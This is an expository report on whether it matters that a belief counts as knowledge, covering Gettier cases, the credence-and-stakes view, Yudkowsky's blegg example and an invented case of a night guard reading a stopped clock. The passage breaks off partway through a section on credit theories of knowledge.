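# Does it matter whether a belief counts as knowledge? Practical stakes and the purposes of the classification

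## The question, and four ways of saying that it does not matter

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and with what makes a belief reasonable. Much of the work in it, especially in the later twentieth century, was about which beliefs count as knowledge. Knowledge here means knowing that something is so, for instance that the shop is shut or that Vienna is the capital of Austria, as opposed to knowing a person. In this report, a knowledge verdict is the yes-or-no answer to whether a given belief is knowledge.

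Outside philosophy, people who ask whether someone knows something usually want to settle a further question. A detective who asks whether a neighbour really knows that the van was white is deciding whether to rely on the neighbour. A judge who asks whether a shopkeeper knew that the goods were stolen is deciding whether to punish the shopkeeper. We can call this further question the purpose question. Some writers think that the purpose question is the one worth asking, and that whether someone knows is of little interest apart from it. Others have made claims that sound similar but mean something else. To tell these claims apart, one needs to know how philosophers defined knowledge and how that definition failed.

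### Justified true belief

The definition has three parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) goes through them in turn.

To know something, a person must believe it. Belief here means outright belief, where the person has settled the question. A supporter who considers the home side favourites but accepts that they could well lose does not yet believe outright that they will win.

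The belief must also be true. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. Philosophers call knowledge factive because a person can know a claim only if it is true. Belief is not factive, since people often believe falsehoods. When the home side wins after a surprise comeback, some spectators may say they "knew" it would lose, but most epistemologists treat that as exaggeration. A claim can be true even if nobody ever finds out. If a tossed coin lands heads and nobody ever looks at it, it is still true that it landed heads.

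Finally, the person must have good reasons for the belief, which is what philosophers mean by justification. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails may be right, but a lucky guess is not knowledge. Plato's Socrates gives the example of a lawyer who tricks a jury into a belief that happens to be true. The person need not be able to state the reasons. Most people who know that five plus five is ten have never tried to justify it and might struggle to if asked. Some philosophers think justification depends on the evidence a person has, while others think it depends on the reliability of the process that produced the belief. Most of them agree that a justified belief can be false, because good evidence sometimes misleads.

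Together, the parts define knowledge as justified true belief, which textbooks call the traditional definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is "a bit of a convenient fiction" that philosophers ever widely accepted this definition, and the people who spelled it out were mostly its critics.

### The sheep in the field

The most famous of those attackers was Edmund Gettier, then a little-known philosopher in Detroit. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) describes, in less than three pages, two situations in which a person has a justified true belief but does not have knowledge. Philosophers now call such situations Gettier cases. The argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is also justified in believing the second.

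An example from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm is easier to picture than either of Gettier's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* gives roughly this version. A walker stops beside a field, sees what looks like a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The belief is justified, since the animal looks exactly like a sheep and nothing suggests a trick. But the animal is a dog in disguise. The walker's belief is still true, because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind a hill in the middle of the field.

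The walker therefore has a justified true belief, but almost all epistemologists deny that the walker knows there is a sheep in the field. The walker's reason for the belief is the sight of the dog, which has nothing to do with the hidden sheep that makes the belief true. If the hidden sheep were not there, the walker would hold the same belief for the same reason and be wrong.

Such cases are easy to produce. Turri's *In Gettier's wake* describes a recipe from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski: take a well-justified belief, add bad luck that would normally make it false, then add good luck that cancels the bad. Such cases also predate Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined thirsty travellers who hurry towards a mirage and find water there under a rock.

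Philosophers tried for decades to repair the definition. One obvious repair requires that the belief not rest on a falsehood, since the walker starts from the false thought that this animal is a sheep. But Turri describes a man who sees a woman in a dress he takes to be indigo and concludes that it is not scarlet. The dress is ultramarine, so he has reasoned from a falsehood, yet he surely knows that it is not scarlet. Another repair requires that the fact itself cause the belief. But suppose that a farmer disguised the dog to fool the walker, and did so because there was a sheep in the field. The sheep now indirectly causes the walker's belief, but the walker seems no closer to knowing.

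Zagzebski argued in 1994 that the trouble is general. If a justified false belief can meet the extra condition, one can change the story so that the belief comes out true by luck. No repaired definition has won general acceptance. Some philosophers, following Timothy Williamson, have concluded that the search for a definition was a mistake because knowledge is too basic to break into parts.

### Credence and stakes

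Outright belief is all or nothing, but confidence comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that the claim is true, 0 is certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means that the two seem equally likely. Someone who sees a greyish sky and thinks rain is possible but unlikely might have a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. This person can still make plans without an outright belief about whether it will rain.

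Stakes are what a person stands to gain or lose depending on whether a belief they act on is true. For example, a waiter tells two diners that the sauce contains no nuts. One dislikes nuts, and the other is severely allergic to them. Both diners have the same evidence, but if the waiter is wrong, the first will have a spoiled meal and the second could die.

### Four claims

Four claims about the unimportance of knowledge are easy to run together:

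1. What knowledge adds to justified true belief is of no importance.
2. Given the probabilities and the stakes, knowledge makes no difference to what a person should do.
3. A knowledge verdict is worth having only as an answer to some purpose question.
4. The concept of knowledge does harm.

The walker illustrates the claim about justified true belief. The walker's belief that there is a sheep in the field is true and perfectly reasonable. It lacks only whatever would have kept it from being true by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Mark Kaplan held in 1985 that this lack does not matter. *Gettier Non-Problems* (Grimmelmann 2026) comes to much the same conclusion.

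The claim about action comes from a theory of rational choice that Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, call the standard picture and go on to reject. On that theory, a person weighs how good or bad each possible outcome would be by how likely it is, and takes the option that does best overall. In the example of the grey sky, the person has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. If a soaking would be ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, the risk of a soaking counts for 0.3 × 10, or three times the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, so the person should take it. This calculation uses the person's credence and how bad the two outcomes would be, but not whether the person knows anything about the coming weather.

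A recent example from law illustrates the claim about purposes. Enoch (2025), in *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings*, imagines an appeal judge about to decide a case that depends on what someone knew. A clerk tells the judge that epistemologists have found a new condition on knowledge. Enoch thinks it would be ridiculous for the judge to switch sides for that reason. The judge should work out what "knowledge" ought to mean for the legal purpose at hand, which depends on practical considerations that epistemologists have no reason to weigh. Enoch still believes that philosophy, done well, bears on everything, and objects only to applying its definitions directly in court.

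Papineau (2019) goes further than any of these views in *The disvalue of knowledge*, arguing that the concept of knowledge is harmful and calling it a relic of a bygone age.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "knowledge", which can mean a state that someone is in or the concept people use to classify one another's beliefs. Queloz, in *Our most abstract concepts emerged as solutions to our needs*, gives the example of a dog that knows where its food is and gets along well enough without any concept of knowledge. Someone could also value the state highly and still think that classifying beliefs is a waste of time. The claims about justified true belief and about action concern the state, while those about purposes and about harm concern the classifying.

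In fact a person could hold any one of the four claims and reject the other three. Imagine four people.

Anna thinks that freedom from Gettier-style luck has no value. But she also thinks people should act only on beliefs that are true and well supported, whatever the odds. Since knowledge requires justified true belief, whether someone knows still bears, on her view, on what they should do. She also thinks it is worth recording for its own sake that someone was right for good reasons, and she sees no harm in the word "know".

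Ben bases every choice only on credences and stakes. He also thinks knowing how the universe began is one of the finest things a mind can achieve, and far better than being right about it by luck. He wants to find out who has this knowledge, for no further purpose, and he thinks the concept of knowledge is harmless.

Carla finds the concept of knowledge a useful tool, but she asks whether a belief counts as knowledge only when she has to decide whom to rely on. She then cares a good deal about luck, and concluding that the belief is knowledge can change what she does even when the probabilities and the stakes stay the same.

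Dev values knowledge above justified true belief, thinks people should act on what they know, and finds the question of who knows absorbing for its own sake. He has also noticed that people apply the concept badly, arguing over who "really knows" without reading the evidence, and he believes they would be better off without the concept.

All four claims are compatible with people knowing a great deal, so none of them is a form of scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing. Someone can also think that people know little and still value knowledge. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour argues that knowledge requires reasons that guarantee truth, and accepts that people therefore do not know most of what they ordinarily say they know, but he still prizes knowledge as full success in thinking.

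The claims also do not imply that truth is unimportant. Grimmelmann says that truth, belief and justification all matter. Someone who goes by credences still has good reason to want high credences in truths and low ones in falsehoods, because people who are confident of falsehoods will plan badly. Papineau objects that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use evidence, which assumes that it matters whether courts get things right.

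### Why others think the verdict matters

The oldest defence of knowledge is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates observes that a true belief about which road leads to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge will. Plato answers that knowledge is more stable. If the road at first seems to head the wrong way, a traveller with only a true belief may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows is more likely to keep going.

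Hawthorne and Stanley start from the way people criticise one another. Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is, and she and Sarah end up in the wrong street. Sarah can say that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe looks negligent even if the needle turns out to be clean, and having felt very confident is no defence. In their hardest example, a man goes missing in a war. After five years his wife reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries, but then he comes home. Hawthorne and Stanley think he might fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing that he had died, and that he need not be satisfied with the reply that her belief was justified. They add that English speakers find it far more natural to judge conduct with the word "know" than with "justified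 belief", which would be odd if justification were what people fundamentally cared about.

Other philosophers have proposed similar rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists the three most prominent, which make knowledge the standard for asserting something, acting on it and believing it. Alan Millar argues from the nature of inquiry (Millar and Kvanvig, *The Value of Knowledge*, 2011) that people who inquire whether something is true fully achieve their aim only when they know the answer and know how they know it. Otherwise, he says, they are in no position to close the inquiry or vouch for the result. Edward Craig defends the concept of knowledge because it lets people pick out good informants, which they need to do.

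Some theories of knowledge would also change what the four claims mean. Theories of pragmatic encroachment hold that a person's practical situation can affect whether they know something, so knowledge and stakes are not separate. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. If he is right, a judge who decides to ignore knowledge and consider only the evidence is still considering what somebody knows.

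## Asking what a classification is for

People can agree on every fact about a thing and still argue over what to call it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes his main example from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what one means in practice. He does if going round means passing north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being behind and beside it at some point. Once people have separated the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. When a dispute looks like this one, Chalmers suggests asking what difference the answer would make.

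Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, turned this into a general method in *Disguised Queries* (2008). The idea was not new. Reason (2021) points out in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* that Yudkowsky cites James and other pragmatists as inspirations. But his example is unusually clear.

### The sorting factory

A new worker in a factory sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. The staff call the blue, egg-shaped objects bleggs and the red cubes rubes. Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Then a purple egg comes along. Susan, the senior sorter, says it is obviously a blegg, and the worker asks why anyone sorts these things at all. The factory sorts them because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, and both metals are useful in industry.

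Vanadium turns up in about 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs, 95% of purple ones and 92% of hard ones. If a blegg is simply an object with vanadium in it, then colour and fur are only clues, and they sometimes mislead.

Suppose the worker picks up one of the exceptions, an object that is blue, egg-shaped and furry but has palladium inside. It should go in the rube bin, because the bins are there to separate the metals. But nearly all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, almost no rubes do, and bleggs with palladium inside are as likely to glow as other bleggs. So a worker who wants to predict whether this object will glow should treat it as a blegg.

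Whether to call the object a blegg depends on why someone is asking. The useful answer is no for someone sorting it into a bin, and yes for someone about to turn off the light who wants to know whether it will glow. Yudkowsky says that the question "may stand in for different queries on different occasions", and that nobody would have a reason to care about it if it didn't stand in for some query. A dictionary won't help, since no definition can change what is inside the object or whether it glows.

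People may go on wondering even when they have no query left. In a follow-up, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky imagines that the worker has checked every feature of the object and still feels unsure whether it is really a blegg. He guesses that this feeling comes from how the brain classifies things. A network with ten features could link every feature directly to every other, which takes 45 links, or link each one only to a central unit for "blegg", which takes ten. In the second kind of network, the central unit can still be on or off after all the features are settled, and Yudkowsky thinks people experience this as an open question about the object.

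He concludes more from this than it supports. Once all the features are known, the label doesn't improve anyone's predictions, but someone might care about it for another reason. Ben, in the previous section, wants to find out who knows how the universe began because he thinks such knowledge is a fine thing to have. Bleggs are a poor test of Ben's view, because nobody admires an object for being a blegg.

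### The night guard

The following invented case applies the method to knowledge. It adapts Bertrand Russell's 1948 example, quoted in OpenStax's *Knowledge*, of a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right.

A night guard at a warehouse has to write down when vehicles leave. A van drives out, and the guard looks at the wall clock and writes "2:00" in the log. The van did leave at 2:00 in the morning, but the clock had stopped twelve hours earlier, at 2:00 in the afternoon. It had kept good time for years, and the guard had just come on duty and had not looked at it before.

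The guard has a justified true belief about when the van left, but most people would say the guard does not know when it left. What could anyone use that verdict for?

The warehouse manager has to decide whether to rely on the guard's next reading. If the clock is still stopped, the manager shouldn't, because the guard will also record a lorry that leaves at 3:15 as leaving at 2:00. Someone told only that the guard did not know when the van left might have guessed this, since people who are right by luck are often wrong the next time. But suppose a cleaner changed the clock's battery at 2:05 and set it to the right time. The guard still did not know when the van left, yet the 3:15 entry will be correct. Learning that the guard did not know also doesn't help the manager decide whether to replace the guard or the clock. The guard is honest and careful, has good eyesight, and would do the job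 well with a wristwatch.

A clerk has to decide whether to act on the record, for instance by paying the driver for a 2:00 start. Suppose vans leave on the hour and, before opening the log, the clerk thinks 1:00, 2:00, 3:00, 4:00 and 5:00 are equally likely, so the clerk's credence in 2:00 is 0.2. If the clock was working, the entry would raise that credence almost to 1. If the clock had stopped at 2:00, the guard would have written "2:00" whenever the van left, so a clerk who finds this out should go back to 0.2. In this case, judging that the guard did not know leads the clerk to the right decision, which is not to act on the log alone. But if a camera at the gate also shows the van leaving at 2:00, the clerk can pay the driver even though the guard did not know.

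The clerk also has to learn something before reaching the verdict, and what the clerk learns already settles whether to use the log. To say that the guard was right by luck, the clerk must have found out when the van left, and then no longer needs the log. A clerk who has found out only that the clock had stopped can infer from this that the guard did not know, but the stopped clock is already enough to show that the log is worthless.

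Suppose the driver is on trial, and the court has to decide when the van left. If the court learns about the clock in time, it is in the same position as the clerk and should not rest a finding on the log alone. The case is harder if the court relies on the log, and the stopped clock and the camera footage emerge only after the trial. The finding was correct, but the court had no good basis for it. People who agree that the guard did not know could still disagree about whether the finding should stand. They would have to decide whether a trial is only meant to get the facts right or must also do so in a proper way.

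The verdict is least useful for assigning blame. The guard did what any careful guard would do and deserves no blame. Otto, a guard at another warehouse, noticed an hour ago that his clock had stopped at 2:00. When a van leaves, he copies down "2:00" anyway, assuming that it must be about right, and by chance it is exactly right. Otto did not know when the van left either, but he is to blame. Someone who agrees with Hawthorne and Stanley that people should act only on what they know could say that both guards fell short and only the first has an excuse. But whether a guard has an excuse depends on what the guard had noticed about the clock, so we cannot work it out from the verdict about the van.

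Grimmelmann proposes to replace "What do we know?" with "What are we justified in believing?", which he considers a far more useful question. It is better for assigning blame, because the first guard was justified in trusting the clock and Otto was not. It is worse for deciding whether to rely on the clock's next reading, because the manager shouldn't rely on it even though the first guard was entirely justified in trusting the clock. What the manager is justified in believing depends on what the manager has found out about the clock, so the manager might as well ask about the clock directly.

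*Philosophical analysis of knowledge*, a set of unsigned notes, points out that a lucky match that keeps repeating starts to feel like knowledge. Suppose the van leaves at 2:00 every night and is the only vehicle the guard ever logs. The stopped clock will then give the right time every night. After a month, people might well disagree about whether the guard knows when the van left. The manager doesn't need to settle that question. Either way, the log will be right as long as the van leaves on time and wrong on the first night it leaves late, which is probably the night someone will want to check.

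### One category, many uses

A critic could accept all of this and still think that the method overlooks why categories are useful. A good category supports many inferences, including some that nobody had in mind when they drew it up, so its use goes beyond answering any one query. Zack Davis, who also writes on LessWrong, has developed this point at length, though he admires Yudkowsky's method.

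In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), Davis imagines an automated version of the factory. A program identifies the objects from camera images and sends a one-word label such as "BLEGG" to the other machines. The robot arm uses the label to choose a bin. Further along, an ore-extracting machine uses the same label to choose a drilling pattern, then adjusts its speed to how brightly the object glows. Sending both machines a short label requires much less data than sending each of them everything from the camera. The engineers could also later add a third machine that uses the same labels for a purpose they have not thought of yet.

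People use the word "knows" in much the same way. If a colleague says that the guard knows when the van left, a listener can infer that the guard is right about the time, has some reason for believing it, and is probably worth asking about the next van. Philosophers have used the last of these inferences to defend the value of knowledge. As Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues explain in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*, Goldman and Olsson treat knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable process, and argue that it is worth more than other true belief because the same process will probably produce more true beliefs. Their argument depends on four empirical assumptions, and it also works only if the person keeps using the same process, which is why the cleaner's new battery mattered so much to the manager. Matthew Weiner defends the concept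 of knowledge more broadly, as a convenient bundle of useful properties, while Edward Craig concentrates on its use in finding good informants.

Programmers at the company Genius found a use for Gettier's work in debugging. *The three-page paper that shook philosophy* describes how emails from the company's web app stopped arriving just after someone had changed the code that handled them. The change did seem to contain a bug, but the emails had stopped because the outside service that delivered them had failed at almost the same moment. The programmers began to call such situations "gettiers". A philosopher might say that these are not true Gettier cases, as the article notes, but the label was still useful because it helped the programmers remember not to settle for the first plausible cause.

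Davis does not conclude that one category is as good as another. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), he gives the example of a word that ancient sailors used for salmon, sharks and dolphins. Someone who had never seen a dolphin could correctly infer from the word that it had fins and a streamlined body, but would be wrong to infer that it laid eggs, as 97% of known fish species do. Dolphins are like fish in some features and like other mammals in others. People's purposes can determine which features they pay attention to, but not which animals share them. In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, O'Connor uses mathematical games to reach a similar view of perception. She argues that organisms evolve to group situations in which similar actions have similar results, so the groupings depend on both the world and what the organism does in it.

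This matters for Enoch's advice that a judge should work out what "knowledge" ought to mean for a legal purpose. Davis gives an example of what can go wrong when people change a label for the sake of one use. Suppose that two thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the other third have high pay and a grand title. Applicants can tell the pay from the title. Because staff like grand titles, employers then give them to half of the low-paid jobs and change nothing else. Only half of the jobs with grand titles now pay well. The title used to carry about 0.92 bits of information about pay and now carries about 0.25. Similarly, a court might have good reasons to say that people "know" whatever they ought to have found out, but anyone who then read in a newspaper that the defendant "knew" would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

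The objection defeats a crude version of the method, on which every use of "know" stands in for exactly one question, but a more careful version survives. As long as the useful features occur together, nobody needs to ask what the label is for, and a manager whose clock works can simply say that the guard knows. People need to ask when some of the features are present without the others, because then some of the usual inferences fail and people can't tell from the label which ones. Gettier cases are always like this, since philosophers construct them by separating features that normally occur together.

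The claim about purposes also has to be looser, because a knowledge verdict may be worth recording to answer a question nobody has asked yet. People who keep records often can't tell who will read them. Still, a guard who wrote "2:00, by the wall clock" would help later readers more than one who wrote "2:00, known".

Hilary Kornblith holds that knowledge is a natural kind, like water, because scientists who study animal behaviour need the category in their explanations. If so, people could investigate knowledge without having a practical use for it, as chemists investigate water. Horvath (2016), in *Conceptual analysis and natural kinds*, finds several problems with inferring that something is a natural kind from the fact that it is needed in explanations. Chalmers thinks Kornblith would do better to talk only about the explanations. If some state of an animal explains how it finds food,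 that is reason enough to study the state, and it matters little whether the state deserves the name "knowledge".

### Purposes that already involve knowledge

Sometimes the purpose of a verdict about knowledge is itself stated using the word "know", so asking what the verdict is for doesn't remove the need for it. Chalmers points out that in laws, contracts and promises a great deal can depend on what a word covers. Suppose the warehouse's insurance policy covers a stolen van only if the guard knew when it left. The company will then need a verdict on whether the guard knew, and the facts about the clock and the camera can't replace it. One can still ask why the insurer included the condition and interpret "knew" in that light, as Enoch would have a judge do. But the verdict matters here only because of the policy's wording. If the policy had required only a correct entry in the log, nobody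 would have needed to ask what the guard knew.

It would be more serious if some purposes could not be stated without the concept of knowledge. Chalmers's test helps here. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its near-synonyms, then see whether they can still state part of their original disagreement. Suppose two investigators disagree about whether the night guard knew when the van left. They agree to say "loose knowledge" for any justified true belief and "strict knowledge" for one that is not true by luck. Both accept that the guard had loose knowledge but not strict knowledge. If they also agree about the log, the court and the blame, they were only arguing about a word. If one of them thinks a court may rely on a witness with loose knowledge and the other denies it, they still have a substantive disagreement.

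But the test has an exception. Two people may agree on every other fact about an action and disagree about whether it was right. Without "right", "ought" or any other moral word, they can't state their disagreement, but that doesn't mean they were only arguing about a word. Chalmers calls concepts of this sort bedrock. His tentative list includes what people ought to believe but leaves out knowledge, although he notes that some philosophers may think "know" belongs there. He has no sure way to tell which concepts are bedrock, but one sign is that a concept often appears in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself. Knowledge has resisted analysis for sixty years, and Williamson uses it to say what evidence is, so the suggestion that it is bedrock deserves to be taken seriously.

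Defenders of the claim about purposes have to restrict what counts as a purpose question. If "Does the guard know?" can count as one, the claim rules out nothing. Even Dev, who is interested in who knows for its own sake, could say that his purpose was to find out who knows. So the purpose question must be one that people can ask without using "know" or its near-synonyms. The claim may then be true for some purposes and false for others.

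The manager's question passes this test easily, since the manager is only asking whether the next entry will match the time the lorry leaves. The clerk's question passes if it is about credences and stakes. But if Williamson is right, the clerk's credences should depend on the clerk's evidence, which is whatever the clerk knows, so the question still depends on the concept of knowledge.

Blame is the hardest of these purposes to restate without mentioning knowledge. Otto was at fault because he had noticed that the clock was not moving, and to notice something is to come to know it. One could say instead that he believed, with good reason, that the clock had stopped. But suppose a usually reliable colleague tells Petra that the clock has stopped, and she believes him, although it is running perfectly. When a van leaves, she copies down the time from the clock anyway, without checking it against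 her watch. Petra does not know that the clock has stopped, because it hasn't. If she is as much to blame as Otto, then blame here depends on justified belief and not on knowledge. Anyone who thinks Otto is more to blame still has to show that this is because he knew, and not just because his belief was true and hers was false.

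## Whether knowledge matters when we judge a belief

Sometimes people judge a belief without having to decide anything else. Suppose a supervisor reads the night guard's log the next morning and only wants to judge how well the guard did at finding out when the van left. The guard had trusted a stopped clock that happened to show the right time. The supervisor can say that the guard was careful and that the entry is correct. Is it worth adding that the guard did not know when the van left?

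### Kaplan's argument

Mark Kaplan argued in *It's Not What You Know That Counts* (1985) that it is not. One can set out the argument like this:

1. A person in a Gettier case has inquired properly, because their belief is justified.
2. Their belief is true, so they are not mistaken.
3. When we judge a belief, we should care only about whether the person inquired properly and whether the belief is true.
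4. So when we deny that a person in a Gettier case knows, we are not pointing out anything we should care about.

The first two premises are true of every Gettier case, because philosophers build the cases that way. Premise 3 carries the weight.

The view that only justification matters here is more plausible than it looks. Suppose the supervisor complains that the guard should have compared the clock with a phone. If a careful guard would have done that, this guard's belief was not justified, and the example is not a Gettier case. Otherwise, the complaint is unfair. The guard also could not have used the verdict that the belief fell short of knowledge. The only way to follow the advice "make sure you know" is to make sure you have good reasons, which the guard had already done. If the guard had noticed that the clock had stopped, the belief would no longer have been justified, and that alone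 would have been enough reason to look for another clock.

People think less of someone who keeps guessing, even when the guesses are right. Jones (1997) adds in *Why Do We Value Knowledge?* that people stop trusting such a person as an informant. But Kaplan can agree with both points, because a guesser has no justification.

Kaplan has a harder time explaining why people talk about knowledge so much. Hannon notes in *Knowledge, Concept of* that "know" is among the ten most common English verbs, and that people use it far more often than "justification" or "reliability" when they assess what someone thinks. One explanation, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Gettier cases are presumably rare, so justified true beliefs are almost always free of Gettier-style luck, and people could easily mistakenly credit the value of the justified true belief to the absence of luck.

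### The Swiss Army knife

Matthew Weiner thinks, roughly, that knowledge doesn't matter in itself. But he thinks the concept of knowledge is useful, and he explains why in *Practical Reasoning and the Concept of Knowledge*, a chapter of Haddock, Millar and Pritchard's *Epistemic Value* (2009).

Imagine a magazine that rates off-road vehicles as fit for rallies in Colorado if they have enough range, power, cargo space and ground clearance. If there were only one rally and it required all four, every competitor would need a vehicle with that rating. But if there are many rallies, some with steep climbs and others with long stretches between fuel stops, none of them requires the rating as such. Drivers will still look for it, because they can learn four useful things about a vehicle from it at once.

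Weiner thinks that knowledge is like the rating when there are many rallies. Suppose a shopper holds one ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize that would pay for an African safari. The shopper assumes that a safari next year is out of the question and buys a guidebook to somewhere nearby. If we care about how things turn out, this was a good assumption to reason from if the ticket loses and a bad one if it wins. If we care about whether the shopper reasoned sensibly, it was good either way, since it would be silly to choose guidebooks on the strength of a lottery ticket. The first assessment depends on whether the assumption is true and the second on whether it is justified, so neither depends on whether the shopper knew that a safari was out of the question.

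Someone who agrees with Williamson that our evidence is what we know might object that it is never rational to reason from something we do not know. Weiner imagines two shoppers who are exactly alike, except that one holds the winning ticket. Both buy their guidebooks before the draw. It is hard to believe that one reasoned well and the other badly.

People talk about knowledge, then, because they often can't tell which assessment a listener will want to make, and the word "knows" covers both.

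This doesn't yet explain why people refuse to say "know" in Gettier cases, where the belief is both true and justified. Weiner answers that whatever makes a belief justified usually also makes it true. People get used to this, so when one thing justifies a belief and another makes it true, they feel that something is missing, much as someone used to a Swiss Army knife might feel dissatisfied with the same tools loose in a pocket. This is a guess about psychology, and Weiner offers no experiments to support it. But Kaplan needs some explanation of this kind, and this one is at least believable.

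Grimmelmann, who says he is no philosopher, is more dismissive of the concept. He thinks truth, belief and justification matter, but knowledge also requires the right connection between what justifies a belief and what makes it true. That connection can hold or fail by chance, so he concludes that knowledge is "too contingent to matter". But chance can also decide whether a justified belief is true. If the van had left at 2:10, the same careful guard would have made a false entry. Grimmelmann doesn't conclude that truth is too contingent to matter, so he needs some other reason for dismissing knowledge. Kaplan's premise 3 would give him one, but then he wouldn't need the point about chance.

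### The burglar who gives up

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them down, and says that a true belief becomes knowledge when it is tied down. Williamson gives the modern example of a burglar who spends a whole night ransacking a house, at growing risk of discovery, because he knows that there is a diamond in it. Suppose instead that someone had told him the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would have had a justified true belief that there was a diamond in the house, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

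Weiner replies with a story about two burglars. An informant tells Raffles only that there is a diamond somewhere in the house, and tells Moriarty that it is under the bed. Moriarty looks there, finds nothing and goes home, while Raffles keeps searching and finds it. But Raffles would also have found it if he had believed it was in the house without any evidence and refused to give up that belief. Given what the informant told him, it would be reasonable for him to keep searching even if the house contained no diamond, because nothing he came across would give him a good reason to stop. Success therefore takes a true belief that lasts, while a reasonable search takes a justification that lasts, and a burglar can have either without knowledge.

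The example still causes trouble for Kaplan. When Moriarty sets out, he has weighed his evidence properly and he is right that there is a diamond in the house. Yet he is worse off than Raffles, because searching the first place he looks will undermine his belief. So whether a belief will last also matters, and premise 3 leaves this out.

However, whether a belief counts as knowledge is only a rough guide to whether it will last. The guard's belief about the van could last for years if nobody mentions that the clock had stopped. A guard whose clock was working could know when the van left but lose the belief the next morning because a colleague jokes that the clock had stopped.

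Alan Millar has a different objection to Kaplan. He holds that an inquiry fully achieves its aim only when the inquirer comes to know the answer, so the guard's inquiry fell short even though the guard did nothing wrong and got the time right. In *Why Knowledge Matters* (Millar 2011), Millar accepts that knowledge matters because truth matters, but denies that this is the same as mattering because true belief matters. Grimm, in a review of *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, agrees that inquirers want to possess the truth securely, but points out that we can explain what this means without using the word "know". A belief is secure if it could not easily have been false. The guard's belief could easily have been false, since the van only had to leave a few minutes later.

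Weiner doubts that even this kind of security matters much, because we mostly care about being right in the actual world, not in situations that never came about. That seems fair if the supervisor is judging only last night's entry, but it is less convincing if the same guard will use the same clock tonight.

### Two cups of coffee

Kaplan and Grimmelmann both assume that justification matters. An example from Linda Zagzebski, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, casts doubt on even this. Two cups of coffee are equally good, but one comes from a reliable machine and the other from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. The reliable machine is worth more, but its cup of coffee isn't. Similarly, if a reliable way of forming beliefs is good only because it tends to produce true ones, then a belief that is already true is no better for having been formed reliably. Philosophers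 call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth seems to swamp any value the method might have added.

Writers usually raise the swamping problem against the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, but Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis have argued that it applies much more widely. If a good method adds nothing to a belief that is already true, it should also add nothing to a belief that has turned out false, just as a bad cup of coffee is no better for having come from a good machine. Since every belief is either true or false, justification never makes a belief better if it is valuable only as a means to truth. Other philosophers dispute the argument, but it should make Kaplan's supporters wary of using swamping against knowledge, because the same reasoning could undermine justification, which they want to keep.

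The coffee example is convincing partly because we already know how both cups taste. Someone who doesn't know has an excellent reason to pick the cup from the reliable machine. People who judge a belief often have no independent way to check whether it is true, so they have a similar reason to consider how it was formed. A supervisor who has only the log, for example, should care a great deal whether the clock is reliable.

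Goldman and Olsson have a second reply to the swamping problem. As Haddock and colleagues explain it, people first value reliable methods for their results and later come to value them independently, so a true belief from a reliable method has two good things about it. This may well describe how people come to feel that knowledge is better than true belief, but it doesn't show that they are right, since people can also grow attached to a method that no longer does them any good.

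Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2013), in *Knowledge and the Value of Cognitive Ability*, move the discussion from beliefs to abilities such as memory and eyesight. A true belief can't swamp the value of an ability, because the person can use the ability again. They compare measuring the value of an ability to judging a doctor. Some patients recover even if their doctor treats them with leeches, and a good cancer specialist may lose many patients, so we should count only the patients who recovered because of what the doctor did. In the same way, we should judge an ability by the true beliefs that people owe to it, and Carter and colleagues suggest that these are cases of knowledge. If so, philosophers would need the concept of knowledge to compare abilities, even if knowing were no better than being right.

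They concede that this depends on what one says about lotteries. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that a ticket will lose is using a method that is almost always right, but most people deny that this person knows the ticket will lose. Even if the suggestion is correct, it gives the supervisor no reason to care whether one particular entry was knowledge.

### Credit for being right

Sometimes a thing's history makes it more valuable. People would value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact replica. Ernest Sosa, John Greco and others think something similar is true of beliefs, and that knowledge is better than other true belief because the person deserves credit for it.

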